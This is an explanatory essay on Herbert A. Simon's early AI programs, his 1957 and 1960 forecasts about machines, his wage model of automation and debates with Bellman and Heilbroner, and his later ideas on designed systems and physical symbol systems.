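# Herbert A. Simon's predictions about artificial intelligence and his views on automation and society

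## The first thinking programs and the four predictions of 1957

Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001) was an American political scientist and economist who helped to found artificial intelligence. He took both his degrees at the University of Chicago, in 1936 and 1943. According to the National Academies Press, he was 33 and chairman of a department at the Illinois Institute of Technology when he moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (now Carnegie Mellon University), where he spent the rest of his career. Throughout his life he studied how people make decisions, especially inside organisations, and he won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for that work. In 1975 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with his collaborator Allen Newell. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the 1960s he expected machines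 to be capable of any human work within twenty years, and he argued that automation would raise wages without causing mass unemployment.

### From choice to search

Simon's forecasts grew out of his theory of choice. Before he worked with computers, he studied how limits on information and computation restrict the rationality of decision makers, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. Economists of the time usually modelled decision makers who know every option, foresee its consequences and pick the best. Simon thought no administrator could do this. His alternative, bounded rationality, describes how agents choose with limited knowledge, time and computing power.

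Such an agent can still choose sensibly by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A maximiser picks the option x with the highest value u(x), so it has to know u for every option. A satisficer sets an acceptable level a, looks at options one at a time, and stops at the first x for which u(x) is at least a. If it finds none, it lowers a. Someone selling a house satisfices when they accept the first offer above a certain price.

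Satisficing gives an agent a rule for when to stop searching, but the agent also needs heuristics, rules of thumb that guide the search toward a solution without guaranteeing one. A chess player, for example, cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so the player considers only a few promising moves. Simon came to regard thinking in general as this kind of selective search, known as heuristic search. He wanted a "less God-like, and more rat-like" picture of the chooser, and *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, from the programming podcast LispCast, connects that phrase directly with the programs he later built.

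By 1955, according to the *Brief Biography* of Simon from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, he believed that a deeper understanding of decisions required a theory of human problem solving, and that only computing offered a way to study one. Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation in California, had come to heuristics by a different route, through the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* set out to teach problem solving through heuristic reasoning. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that, as a student, Newell took every class Polya taught.

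### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon conceived their first program, the Logic Theorist, in December 1955 and wrote it with Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The program worked on theorems of the propositional calculus, the logic of "not", "or" and "if … then".

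One way to find a proof is to start from the axioms and grind out everything that follows until the wanted theorem appears. The number of consequences grows so fast that this is hopeless for all but the shortest proofs. The Logic Theorist started from the other end, with the theorem it had to prove, and looked for a known theorem that would bring the problem closer to home. It had three main ways of doing so:

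- **Substitution.** Look for an axiom or known theorem that becomes identical to the goal once its variables are replaced. If there is one, the proof is finished.
- **Detachment.** To prove B, look for a known theorem of the form "if A then B", and make A the new goal.
- **Chaining.** To prove "if A then C", look for a known theorem "if A then B", and make "if B then C" the new goal.

Theorem 2.06 of *Principia* shows how detachment works. Here → means "if … then", and the goal is to prove (p→q) → ((q→r) → (p→r)). An earlier theorem, 2.04, lets two conditions switch places: (a→(b→c)) → (b→(a→c)). Substituting (q→r) for a, (p→q) for b and (p→r) for c makes the right-hand half of 2.04 identical to the goal. That leaves the left-hand half to prove, (q→r) → ((p→q) → (p→r)). This is theorem 2.05, which is already known, so the search ends. The proof is the same steps in reverse order.

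Often no known theorem completed the proof in one step. The program then kept a list of unsolved subgoals and tried its methods on each, skipping candidates that differed too much from the goal on crude measures such as the number of variables. These shortcuts could discard a step the proof needed, so heuristics like these cannot guarantee that a proof will be found.

The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* notes that for theorem 2.85 it found a new proof that was better than its makers had expected. RAND issued the description of the design in June 1956, and *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* reported the results in February 1957. To write the program, the three men invented list processing, which stores expressions as chains of linked items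 that can grow and be rearranged while the program runs. Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist to the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, though they preferred "complex information processing".

### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's heuristics were closely tied to logic and came largely from its designers' introspection. Its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was meant to remove both limits. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) describe how they asked college sophomores to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and then built GPS to reproduce the students' steps.

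GPS describes a problem in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. The program's main heuristic is means-ends analysis. GPS finds a difference between the current object and the desired one, then chooses an operator known to affect that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes the next goal. The paper's everyday example is a parent who has to get a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can change. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

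A small logic problem illustrates the mechanism. GPS has to turn R·(¬P→Q) into (Q∨P)·R, where · means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds a difference of position: R stands on the left in one and on the right in the other. Its table of differences and operators points to the rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The result is (¬P→Q)·R.
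2. The left-hand parts now differ in their connective, → against ∨. GPS first tries a rule relating "or" to "and". To use it, GPS would have to remove another difference of connective, no easier than the one it began with, so it rejects that goal.
3. It turns to the rule that rewrites A→B as ¬A∨B. With ¬P in the place of A, the two negations cancel and GPS gets (P∨Q)·R.
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule applies again and gives (Q∨P)·R.

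With different definitions, the same heuristics proved the trigonometric identity (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. Newell and colleagues called the program general because they had separated the problem-solving heuristics from the subject matter. This separation meant that people had to supply the objects, the operators, a list of possible differences and a ranking of those differences by difficulty. For logic, people also supplied the table connecting differences with operators, although Newell and colleagues thought a program could easily work that out. A person solving an unfamiliar problem has to find much of this information without help.

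### The address of 14 November 1957

Simon made his best-known forecasts at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical planning, such as scheduling a factory or managing stocks. The main published evidence at the time was the Logic Theorist, because the first report on GPS, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), is dated 30 December 1958, more than a year after the speech. Simon gave the speech, but its content was joint work with Newell. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), makes this point with a line from Genesis about the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau.

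Forty years later, the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied that anyone who wanted to understand the four predictions should read the entire article (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). This is good advice, because the predictions come at the end of an argument about management.

The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long passages of it. Simon began with well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly and in numbers and then solve with known and feasible computing techniques. Operations research had done well with these. A problem is ill-structured if it fails any part of that description. Its variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague, as when someone judges the quality of an educational system. Or it may have no practical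 algorithm, which Simon thought was true of most practical problems. Most executive decisions, and even more certainly most of the very important ones, lay closer to the ill-structured end. Operations research had therefore had more to do with "the production-scheduling clerk" than with the board of directors.

Heuristic programs were to change this. If researchers could work out how people solve problems without an algorithm, they could program a computer to do the same. Simon told the audience that this work had begun. "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans," he said. Much later, he no longer believed in a sharp division between the two kinds of problem. Simon (1973) argued that there was "no real boundary" between them and no reason to expect ill-structured problems to require new kinds of problem-solving process.

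Simon called his assertions very strong and warned that successful examples were "still very few". He cited a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and the Logic Theorist, which discovered proofs. One computer designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music in what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and a competent judge had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting.

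On this basis, and on that of the speed of research, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

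The wording of the fourth prediction comes from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), where the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted it in full. Many quotations, including the one on Conversable Economist, stop at "qualitative statements". This cut makes the prediction almost empty, since nearly any theory that is not a program is a qualitative statement of some sort. The full version makes the bold claim that psychologists would come to express most of their theories as programs or as descriptions of programs. The idea behind it appears in Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958). *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* says that a theory should predict how a problem solver will perform on a given task and explain which processes and mechanisms produce that performance. A program that solves the problem in the way people do meets both requirements.

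Simon added that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has tackled. This last prediction is much broader than the other four and has no date.

### From a few programs to a ten-year date

The argument for ten years was that the programs were already close to the goal and that progress was quick. Newell, Shaw and Simon made the first claim explicitly in 1958. Dreyfus quotes their statement that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the problem-solving power needed for important theorems and significant music.

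The Logic Theorist went from idea to published results in little more than a year. But this quick progress came over a very short time, on problems the researchers had picked themselves, and people pick problems they have some hope of solving. If researchers solve the easy problems first, their early pace is a poor guide to their later one. Dreyfus cites the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on the same mistake of judging by early progress in machine translation, where researchers solved many problems early and concluded that a working system was near, when they had solved the simplest ones and the hard ones remained.

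Newell had written in 1955 that the mechanisms he was proposing for chess were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Since then, a group at Los Alamos had produced a program that could beat a beginner on a reduced board, and another program, on an IBM 704, had played two "passable amateur games" on a full one. A typical chess position offers about thirty legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 810,000 lines of play, and looking three ahead means 729 million. Each additional move for both sides multiplies the work by 900, so a moderate gain in computing speed could not take a program from beginner to champion by brute search alone. To become champion, as the forecast required, a program would need heuristics that discarded almost all of those lines but hardly ever the right one. Nobody had such heuristics yet, and it was not obvious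 that GPS would provide them. Newell and colleagues conceded in 1959 that no existing chess or checkers program made essential use of its central principle, which was to replace a goal with easier subgoals.

The trouble with the theorem prediction is that people chose the statements the Logic Theorist tried to prove. To discover an important new theorem, a machine would also have to find a statement worth proving, and none of Simon's examples did that. The propositional calculus was also an odd example to use for ill-structured problems, because logicians had long had a mechanical test for whether any formula in it is valid. Dreyfus points out that a later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. The existence of such methods weakens the Logic Theorist as evidence about problems for which no algorithm exists, but not as a study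 of how people search for proofs, which is much of what Simon wanted from it.

The predictions about music and psychology depended on people as well as machines. Critics would have to accept the music, and approval from one judge falls short of that. Psychologists would have to change how they wrote their theories, and no advance in computing could force them to.

In Simon's favour, he could point to machines that discovered proofs and composed music, which many educated people in 1957 thought impossible. Other specialists were also optimistic. The Soviet specialist whom Dreyfus mentions thought ten years for chess "conservative", and Herbert Gelernter, who built a program for proving theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. The working programs were good evidence that machines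 could do such things, but very little evidence of how long the harder versions would take. Simon had little to support his date beyond two years of remarkable progress.

Within months, Richard Bellman (1958), who was also at RAND, objected in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He advised those who wished to be "prophets with honor in their own time" to follow what he called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Bellman had invented dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that involve a sequence of decisions. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* describes him as an avid proponent of computers who pursued artificial intelligence himself.

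The joke has a serious point about incentives. Someone who promises a wonder in ten years gets attention immediately and can ask for more time later, while someone who says it will never happen can be embarrassed by a single success. Public forecasts will therefore tend to be optimistic whatever the evidence. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, printed directly after Bellman's letter, Simon and Newell read him as calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and set out to answer each charge in turn. The Principle of Optimism bears mainly on the last two charges, since a forecast that pleases an audience can still be correct. Whether ten years was enough depended on the heuristics.

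## Machines in the firm and the economy: the forecasts and arguments of 1960–1966

In the Pittsburgh speech, Simon had discussed what computers would be able to do. Three years later, he wrote about how they would affect people's jobs in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie Tech's business school. The volume's editors had asked him the question in the title. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, calls the essay marvellous and somewhat neglected, and quotes much of it.

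Writing about the firm of 1985, Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" there would be the technical capability of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". He would be surprised if machines had not duplicated the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Gray (1970), a hostile reviewer in the student newspaper *The Michigan Daily*, reports that Simon also described a factory so nearly automatic that it could, within limits, repair and maintain itself, and expected offices to be easier to automate than factories.

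Simon nevertheless expected people to go on working, at rising wages.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's better-known wording of the forecast comes from *The New Science of Management Decision*, a volume of lectures he also published in 1960. There he said that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

Writers disagree about the date of Simon's twenty-year forecast. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives 1960 and cites page 38 of the lectures. Others give 1965, the year of *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (Simon, 1965). That book is a collection of an essay on the long-range economic effects of automation, the essay on the corporation, and *The New Science of Management Decision*. The forecast itself dates from 1960, so its twenty years ran out in 1980. It had not come true by then, or by 1985.

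The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) misdates the sentence to 1956 and, more seriously, presents Simon as repeating a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that automatic machines would compete with workers as slaves do and cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. Simon was arguing against that conclusion.

Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts of many early AI predictions, quotes the whole passage around the forecast. Just before the famous line, Simon says that comparative advantage will decide which tasks people do and which they leave to machines. Muehlhauser concludes that it "isn't so clear" that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI, since he expected people to keep an advantage in many areas. This reading is too generous, because people would have a comparative advantage in some tasks even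 if machines were better at everything. The context shows that Simon was not predicting a world without jobs, but it does not make his technical claim any less bold.

### Who does what

The principle of comparative advantage goes back to the economist David Ricardo. A manager who types faster than the secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary, because typing takes time away from managing, where the manager's lead is larger.

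Simon expected firms to use computers for the work in which their speed advantage over people was greatest. If a computer did arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but took dictation only a hundred times faster than a stenographer, an hour of computer time could replace a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of stenography. In that case, he expected the share of bookkeepers among employees to fall and the share of stenographers to rise. Similarly, if computers were a hundred times faster than executives at choosing investments but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, he expected computers to choose the investments and executives to handle the grievances.

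People in Simon's circle already distinguished between what machines can do and what it pays to have them do. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) argues that, as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

Simon thought people's greatest remaining comparative advantages were a brain that was a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, senses and hands they could use flexibly, and legs that could carry them wherever they were needed, "on rough terrain as well as smooth". In the lectures he used what he called "some armchair analysis" to predict which jobs people would do. They would do some kinds of manual work, drive earth-moving equipment, solve some of the problems for which no routine existed, and provide services that required meeting customers face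 to face. They would spend less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

The brain is an odd inclusion on this list, since Simon expected machines to match its problem-solving within ten years. On that timetable, hands and legs would keep their advantage over machines for longer, but only while the ground stayed rough. Simon wrote that the two ways to cope with a difficult environment are to "adapt organism to environment or environment to organism". Langlois illustrates the choice with the American West, where early explorers walked and climbed, and railway companies later laid tracks for trains, which could do neither. Similarly, a firm that can afford a flat floor can replace a worker's legs without building a machine that walks.

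Comparative advantage determines how work is divided between people and machines, but not what people earn. If anyone can rent an hour of computer time for $50, and the computer takes dictation a hundred times faster than a stenographer, nobody will pay the stenographer more than 50 cents an hour. Stenographers keep decent wages only if computer time is scarce or expensive. Simon therefore needed a separate argument about wages, which he gives in the opening essay of *The Shape of Automation*.

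### The wage equation

The book is hard to find, and Digitopoly, an economics blog, sets out the argument in a post from 2019. Simon imagines an economy with a single product, which people can either consume or save. What they save becomes capital. Making one unit of the product takes an amount of labour a (the labour coefficient) and an amount of capital b (the capital coefficient). Capital is simply the product itself, put to use in production, so anyone who lends a unit of it wants back that unit plus interest at the rate r. With the wage written as w and the price of the product set at 1, competition pushes costs up to the price:

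wa + (1 + r)b = 1

Simon assumes that the supply of labour is fixed but the supply of capital is not. People save more when the return on capital, r, is above the rate they require and less when it is below, so their preferences determine r in the long run. When a new method makes production cheaper, firms expand and compete for labour and capital. Because r returns to its old level, the whole gain goes to workers as higher wages.

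For example, suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and r = 10% (illustrative values, not Simon's). Capital costs 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44 per unit of output, which leaves 0.56 for half a unit of labour, so the wage is 1.12.

- **A method that saves labour.** Cut a to 0.4. The same 0.56 now goes to 0.4 units of labour, and the wage rises to 1.40.
- **A method that saves capital.** Keep a at 0.5 and cut b to 0.3. Capital now costs 0.33, which leaves 0.67 for labour, and the wage rises to 1.34.

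The first result is surprising because workers get all of the benefit, even though firms need fewer of them for each unit of output and production becomes more capital-intensive. As long as interest stays constant, Simon wrote, better technology "can only produce a rising level of real wages".

He allowed one exception. A method might save labour by using much more capital, make capital scarce and push interest rates up sharply. Take a method with a = 0.1 and b = 0.75. At 10% interest it would raise the wage to 1.75, because capital would cost 0.825 and the remaining 0.175 would go to a tenth of a unit of labour. But the old method used 0.8 units of capital for each unit of labour, and the new one uses 7.5. An economy equipped for the old method has nothing like that much capital. Firms that want to switch bid against each other for what there is, and if some of them still have to use the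 old method, interest rises until the two methods are equally costly:

0.5w + 0.4(1 + r) = 1

0.1w + 0.75(1 + r) = 1

The solution is an interest rate of about 19.4% and a wage of about 1.045. The wage is roughly 7% lower than before the invention, and the gain goes to owners of capital. On Simon's assumptions this doesn't last, because high interest encourages saving, capital accumulates, and the wage eventually rises to 1.75. The equation can't be used to work out how long that takes, and it might be most of a worker's career.

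### Production without labour

Simon had forecast machines that could do any work, so the natural test of his argument is a production method that needs no workers. If the method uses no labor (a = 0) and turns 0.8 units of capital into one unit of output (b = 0.8), the wage drops out of the equation, leaving (1 + r) × 0.8 = 1, so r must be 25%. No saver who can earn 25% this way will lend at 10%.

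People can still work with the old method, but they have to pay the new price for capital. Capital now costs 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 of each unit of output, which leaves 0.5 to pay for half a unit of labour. The wage therefore falls from 1.12 to 1.00.

In Simon's exception, the interest rate rises because capital is scarce, and it comes down again as people save. Here the technology fixes the return at 25% however much capital there is, so saving can't reverse the fall in the wage, which is permanent unless the methods that use labour also improve. The wage falls further as the machines get cheaper. If b falls to 0.5, the wage under the old method is 0.40, and at b = 0.4 it is zero, because people then need as much capital to work as the machines need to work without them.

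The same arithmetic shows how Simon could expect machines to become capable of doing everything and still expect good wages. At 10% interest, a method without labour pays only if b is below about 0.91. Above that level, nobody has a reason to use machines for everything, even though they are capable of it, and the wage stays at 1.12. The two views are therefore compatible as long as fully automatic production is expensive. Simon's position relied on that assumption, which the equation can't test.

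Economists have since reached Simon's main result without knowing about him. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning's "Robot Arithmetic" appeared in the first issue of *AER: Insights* in 2019. According to Digitopoly, it shows that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and that it raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Their model has more than one good and different types of worker. Simon's has one of each, so it cannot show programmers gaining while typists lose, which is the kind of outcome most people who worry about automation have in mind.

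The economist Ben Moll replied under the post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had a project that would "break this result". They drop the assumption that savers will supply any amount of capital at the going rate. If savers need a permanently higher return before they hold more wealth, automation keeps r up. The owners of capital then keep part of the gain that Simon assigned to workers, so the case he treated as an exception becomes much more common.

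Even plentiful capital may not protect wages. Simon takes new methods as given, but firms choose which ones to develop, and having more capital can make it more profitable to develop methods that replace labour. Capital accumulation can then lower wages by increasing automation. Wages can still rise over the long run as capital accumulates if firms also keep finding ways to make workers more productive.

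### Workers and horses

The United States had about 21 million horses in 1915 and 2 million in 1960, according to figures Gray takes from the book. The horse "could no longer produce enough to pay its keep". Simon raised the comparison with workers himself in the first chapter. He answered that the number of horses, unlike the number of people, depends on the market, because people stop breeding horses when they stop needing them.

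This explains why people would not disappear as the horses did, but it does not show that their wages would hold up. If demand for workers falls while their supply stays the same, wages fall. The answer to the comparison with horses therefore depends entirely on the wage equation and on capital staying available at the old rate of interest.

Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate in economics, revived the comparison in the early 1980s, when American unemployment had passed 10% and seemed to be ratcheting up with each recession. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* checks his warning against what followed. Unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 level, and median real wages have not fallen. These four decades are decent evidence for Simon, but the horse's history is a reason for caution. In 1910, after decades of railways, telegraphs and engines, horses were still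 indispensable on farms, in transport and in war. They remained in use alongside machines that did part of their work, and were displaced only when machines could do nearly all of it.

### Heilbroner and the glut

Simon's book came out during a national scare over automation. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, had sent President Johnson *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum on automation and other upheavals, and Johnson set up a national commission on technology and employment. In *The Automation Bogy*, published in *Dissent*, Simon complained that "criers of alarm" were pushing automation up a liberal agenda that had more urgent items. The economist Robert Heilbroner was one of those he named.

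Heilbroner reviewed *The Shape of Automation* in March 1966. *Automation Anxiety* (Technology Job Is No Excuse, 2013) quotes the main passage. Simon had projected that the average family would have $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. Heilbroner replied that the same growth would bring $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 a century on. Long before that, he thought, people would have all they wanted to buy, demand would stop growing, and further gains in productivity could only put people out of work.

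The New York Review of Books printed Simon's answer to Heilbroner in May 1966. Simon agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but said they had not displaced them from the labour market as a whole. Unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of technical advance at nearly the current pace, so he concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" determined how many people had jobs. He responded to the argument about a glut by asking whether Heilbroner expected to have trouble spending $14,000 a year in 1986, and said he had "great respect" for people's ability to think of reasonable uses for $112,000. He believed the world's economic problems in his generation and the next were problems of scarcity.

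Simon had the better of this exchange. The median American family had an income of about $58,000 in 2006, or around $9,400 in 1966 dollars. That is a third of Simon's projection, although his figure was an average, which runs higher than a median. Incomes therefore never rose enough to produce the predicted glut. The shortfall also counts against Simon, who had promised rapidly rising incomes.

The wage equation assumes that firms can sell whatever they make, so Simon had to rely on history to answer the objection about demand. His optimism also depends on how well institutions work, if they determine employment. Heilbroner had a stronger argument, which The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) describes. He feared that machines, having entered farms and factories, would take over the "sorting, filing, checking" skills of the office and go on duplicating social tasks until human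 labour became redundant. People could then still want things but have no wages to buy them with. Simon's letter to the magazine addresses the argument that people's wants can be satisfied and leaves this possibility to the book.

### Winners, losers and later evidence

Simon did not claim that every worker would gain. He thought it followed from the simplest moral reasoning that the society that benefits from a change "should compensate generously those who would otherwise be harmed by it". Gray found this hollow and thought Simon had obviously never talked to the people left behind by the coal mines of Appalachia, for whom displacement was not temporary.

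The rule is sound, but the wage equation does not ensure that anyone will follow it. It is easiest to apply when most wages are rising and only a few trades are in trouble, because the many workers who gain can compensate the few who lose. If the equation gives a lower wage for everyone, the gains go to the owners of capital, and compensation would require a large and possibly permanent transfer from them to workers. Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative, and a transfer on that scale would have been hard to reconcile with his economic conservatism.

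Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, took the radical half more seriously than Simon had. In "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" (1984), he argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labor. Earlier machines had eliminated some jobs and created others that only people could fill. Sufficiently capable AI could fill the new jobs too, so the historical record Simon relied on would no longer be a guide. Nilsson welcomed the prospect because he thought most people would rather do something other than their present jobs, but he saw a problem in how they would get an income. In terms of the wage equation, he expected *a* to approach zero throughout the economy, at a capital cost that firms would gladly pay.

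Employment figures from the first years of generative AI don't show anything that drastic, but they don't fit Simon's assumption that everyone stays employed and that new technology affects wages. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, they found a 13% fall in employment relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. The fall took place over less than three years, and a relative fall of this kind can happen while total employment grows. Firms adjusted by employing fewer young people, while pay in these occupations hardly changed.

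## Designed systems, scarce attention and human goals, 1967–1983

Simon based his economics of automation on the assumption that machines could do anything a person does. In lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the spring of 1968, he gave a general reason to expect such machines. He published the lectures as a book in 1969 and revised it in 1981 and 1996.

### The clock and the ant

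In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes an artifact as a meeting point between two environments. The inner environment is its materials and their organisation, and the outer environment is the place where it has to work. A sundial tells the time well enough in Phoenix, less well in Boston, and not at all in an Arctic winter. A clock for finding longitude at sea needs delicate parts that a mantelpiece clock does not need.

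This division lets an observer predict much of a system's behavior without examining its internal structure. Someone who knows that a firm seeks profit can often tell how it will change its prices when the government taxes its product, without knowing how its managers reach decisions. The effects of the inner environment show only when the system is under strain. Drivers can treat a bridge as a level surface until it is overloaded, when the strength of its materials begins to matter. Bounded rationality applies the same idea to people, whose limits begin to show only on hard problems.

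Simon's best-known illustration is an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because the beach is complex, while the ant only deals with each obstacle as it comes to it. Simon made the same argument about people. He wrote that "human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple" and that the complexity of what they do mostly reflects their surroundings.

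His evidence came from puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters, but a solver who works from the right-hand column and drops each assignment as soon as it leads to a contradiction has to follow only 68 branches. A cleverer solver starts with the columns that leave the least choice. D + D gives T = 0 and carries 1. In another column O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E is 9. A few more steps of this kind nearly finish the puzzle. Once the solver has chosen a strategy, the course of the search depends almost entirely on the puzzle. Across many such tasks, Simon found only a few limits that came from the person solving them. People can hold about seven familiar items in short-term memory, and need perhaps five to ten seconds to move one into long-term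 memory.

On this view, a programmer who wants to reproduce human thinking needs to build only a few things, and can ignore neurons because very different hardware can do the same job. Programs like GPS already had some of these things. Someone who believed this would naturally expect machines to catch up soon.

Simon's comparison of people to an ant on a beach is weakest on memory. He said he was hedging his bets when he counted everything a person has learned as part of the environment. A psychologist may draw the line there, but the ant's beach already exists, whereas a programmer has to supply a machine's knowledge, or a way to learn it, along with the system that uses it. Simon's chess evidence shows how much knowledge that can be. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds. Masters could then put 20 or more pieces back almost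 without error, and weak players hardly any. With pieces placed at random, the masters' advantage nearly vanished. They had no special visual gift but knew a great many patterns, which Simon estimated in the 1970s at around 50,000.

Simon also assumed that his imaginary mechanical ant already had senses and the ability to move, although in 1960 he had expected these to be the hardest parts to replace. So people may well be simple in his sense, but imitating them may still take an enormous amount of work.

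### Watchmakers and safes

A large piece of work is more manageable in stages. Simon (1962) illustrates this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 small assemblies, and he loses only the one he is working on when a customer calls.

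Suppose there is a chance p = 0.01 of a call while either man is adding a part. The average number of parts he must add to get n in a row without a call, including the wasted ones, is

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

For Tempus n is 1,000, and the answer is about 2.3 million. For Hora n is 10, which gives about 10.6 parts for each assembly and 1,170 for the watch, so Hora is about 2,000 times faster. Simon's figure was 4,000, and a reading guide from MIT credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that his calculation is wrong by a factor of two. He counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average loss when a call interrupts, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take all ten parts. He had warned readers not to take the number seriously. His conclusion still holds that complex things can evolve or be built far faster if there are stable forms along the way.

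*The Architecture of Complexity* calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Hora's units are an extreme case. In an office building, for example, temperature differences within a room fade quickly, while differences between rooms last for hours. An engineer can therefore study one room by itself over a few minutes, and can treat each room as having a single temperature over a day. Without this property, anyone who wanted to understand or design a large system would have to think about all of it at once.

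Stable parts also make searching easier. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings has 10²⁰ combinations, so a burglar needs 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only 500 on average. Simon saw design as this sort of search, in which the designer proposes something, checks it, builds on what works and stops when the design is good enough. The search can still fail. "Means for scratching diamonds" is a clear objective, but nobody has a design until they find a material that is hard enough. Many problems also give no signal of partial success, and a chess player three moves into a winning plan may see no sign that it is working.

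### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their 1975 Turing lecture, Newell and Simon turned this picture of thought into a general law. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns such as chalk marks or the states of a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out as a computer runs a program. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", by which they meant action of the same scope as people's.

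Sufficiency means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. The evidence for this claim was working programs. No single failure can refute it, because a better program may succeed. Proof that some part of human intelligence depends on a process no computer can carry out would refute the claim. Long failure despite ample computing power would make it hard to believe.

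The necessity half of the hypothesis is that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. The evidence for it was psychological, since programs that manipulated symbols could reproduce the steps people took when solving problems. A brain or machine that had general intelligence but contained nothing that stood for anything would refute it.

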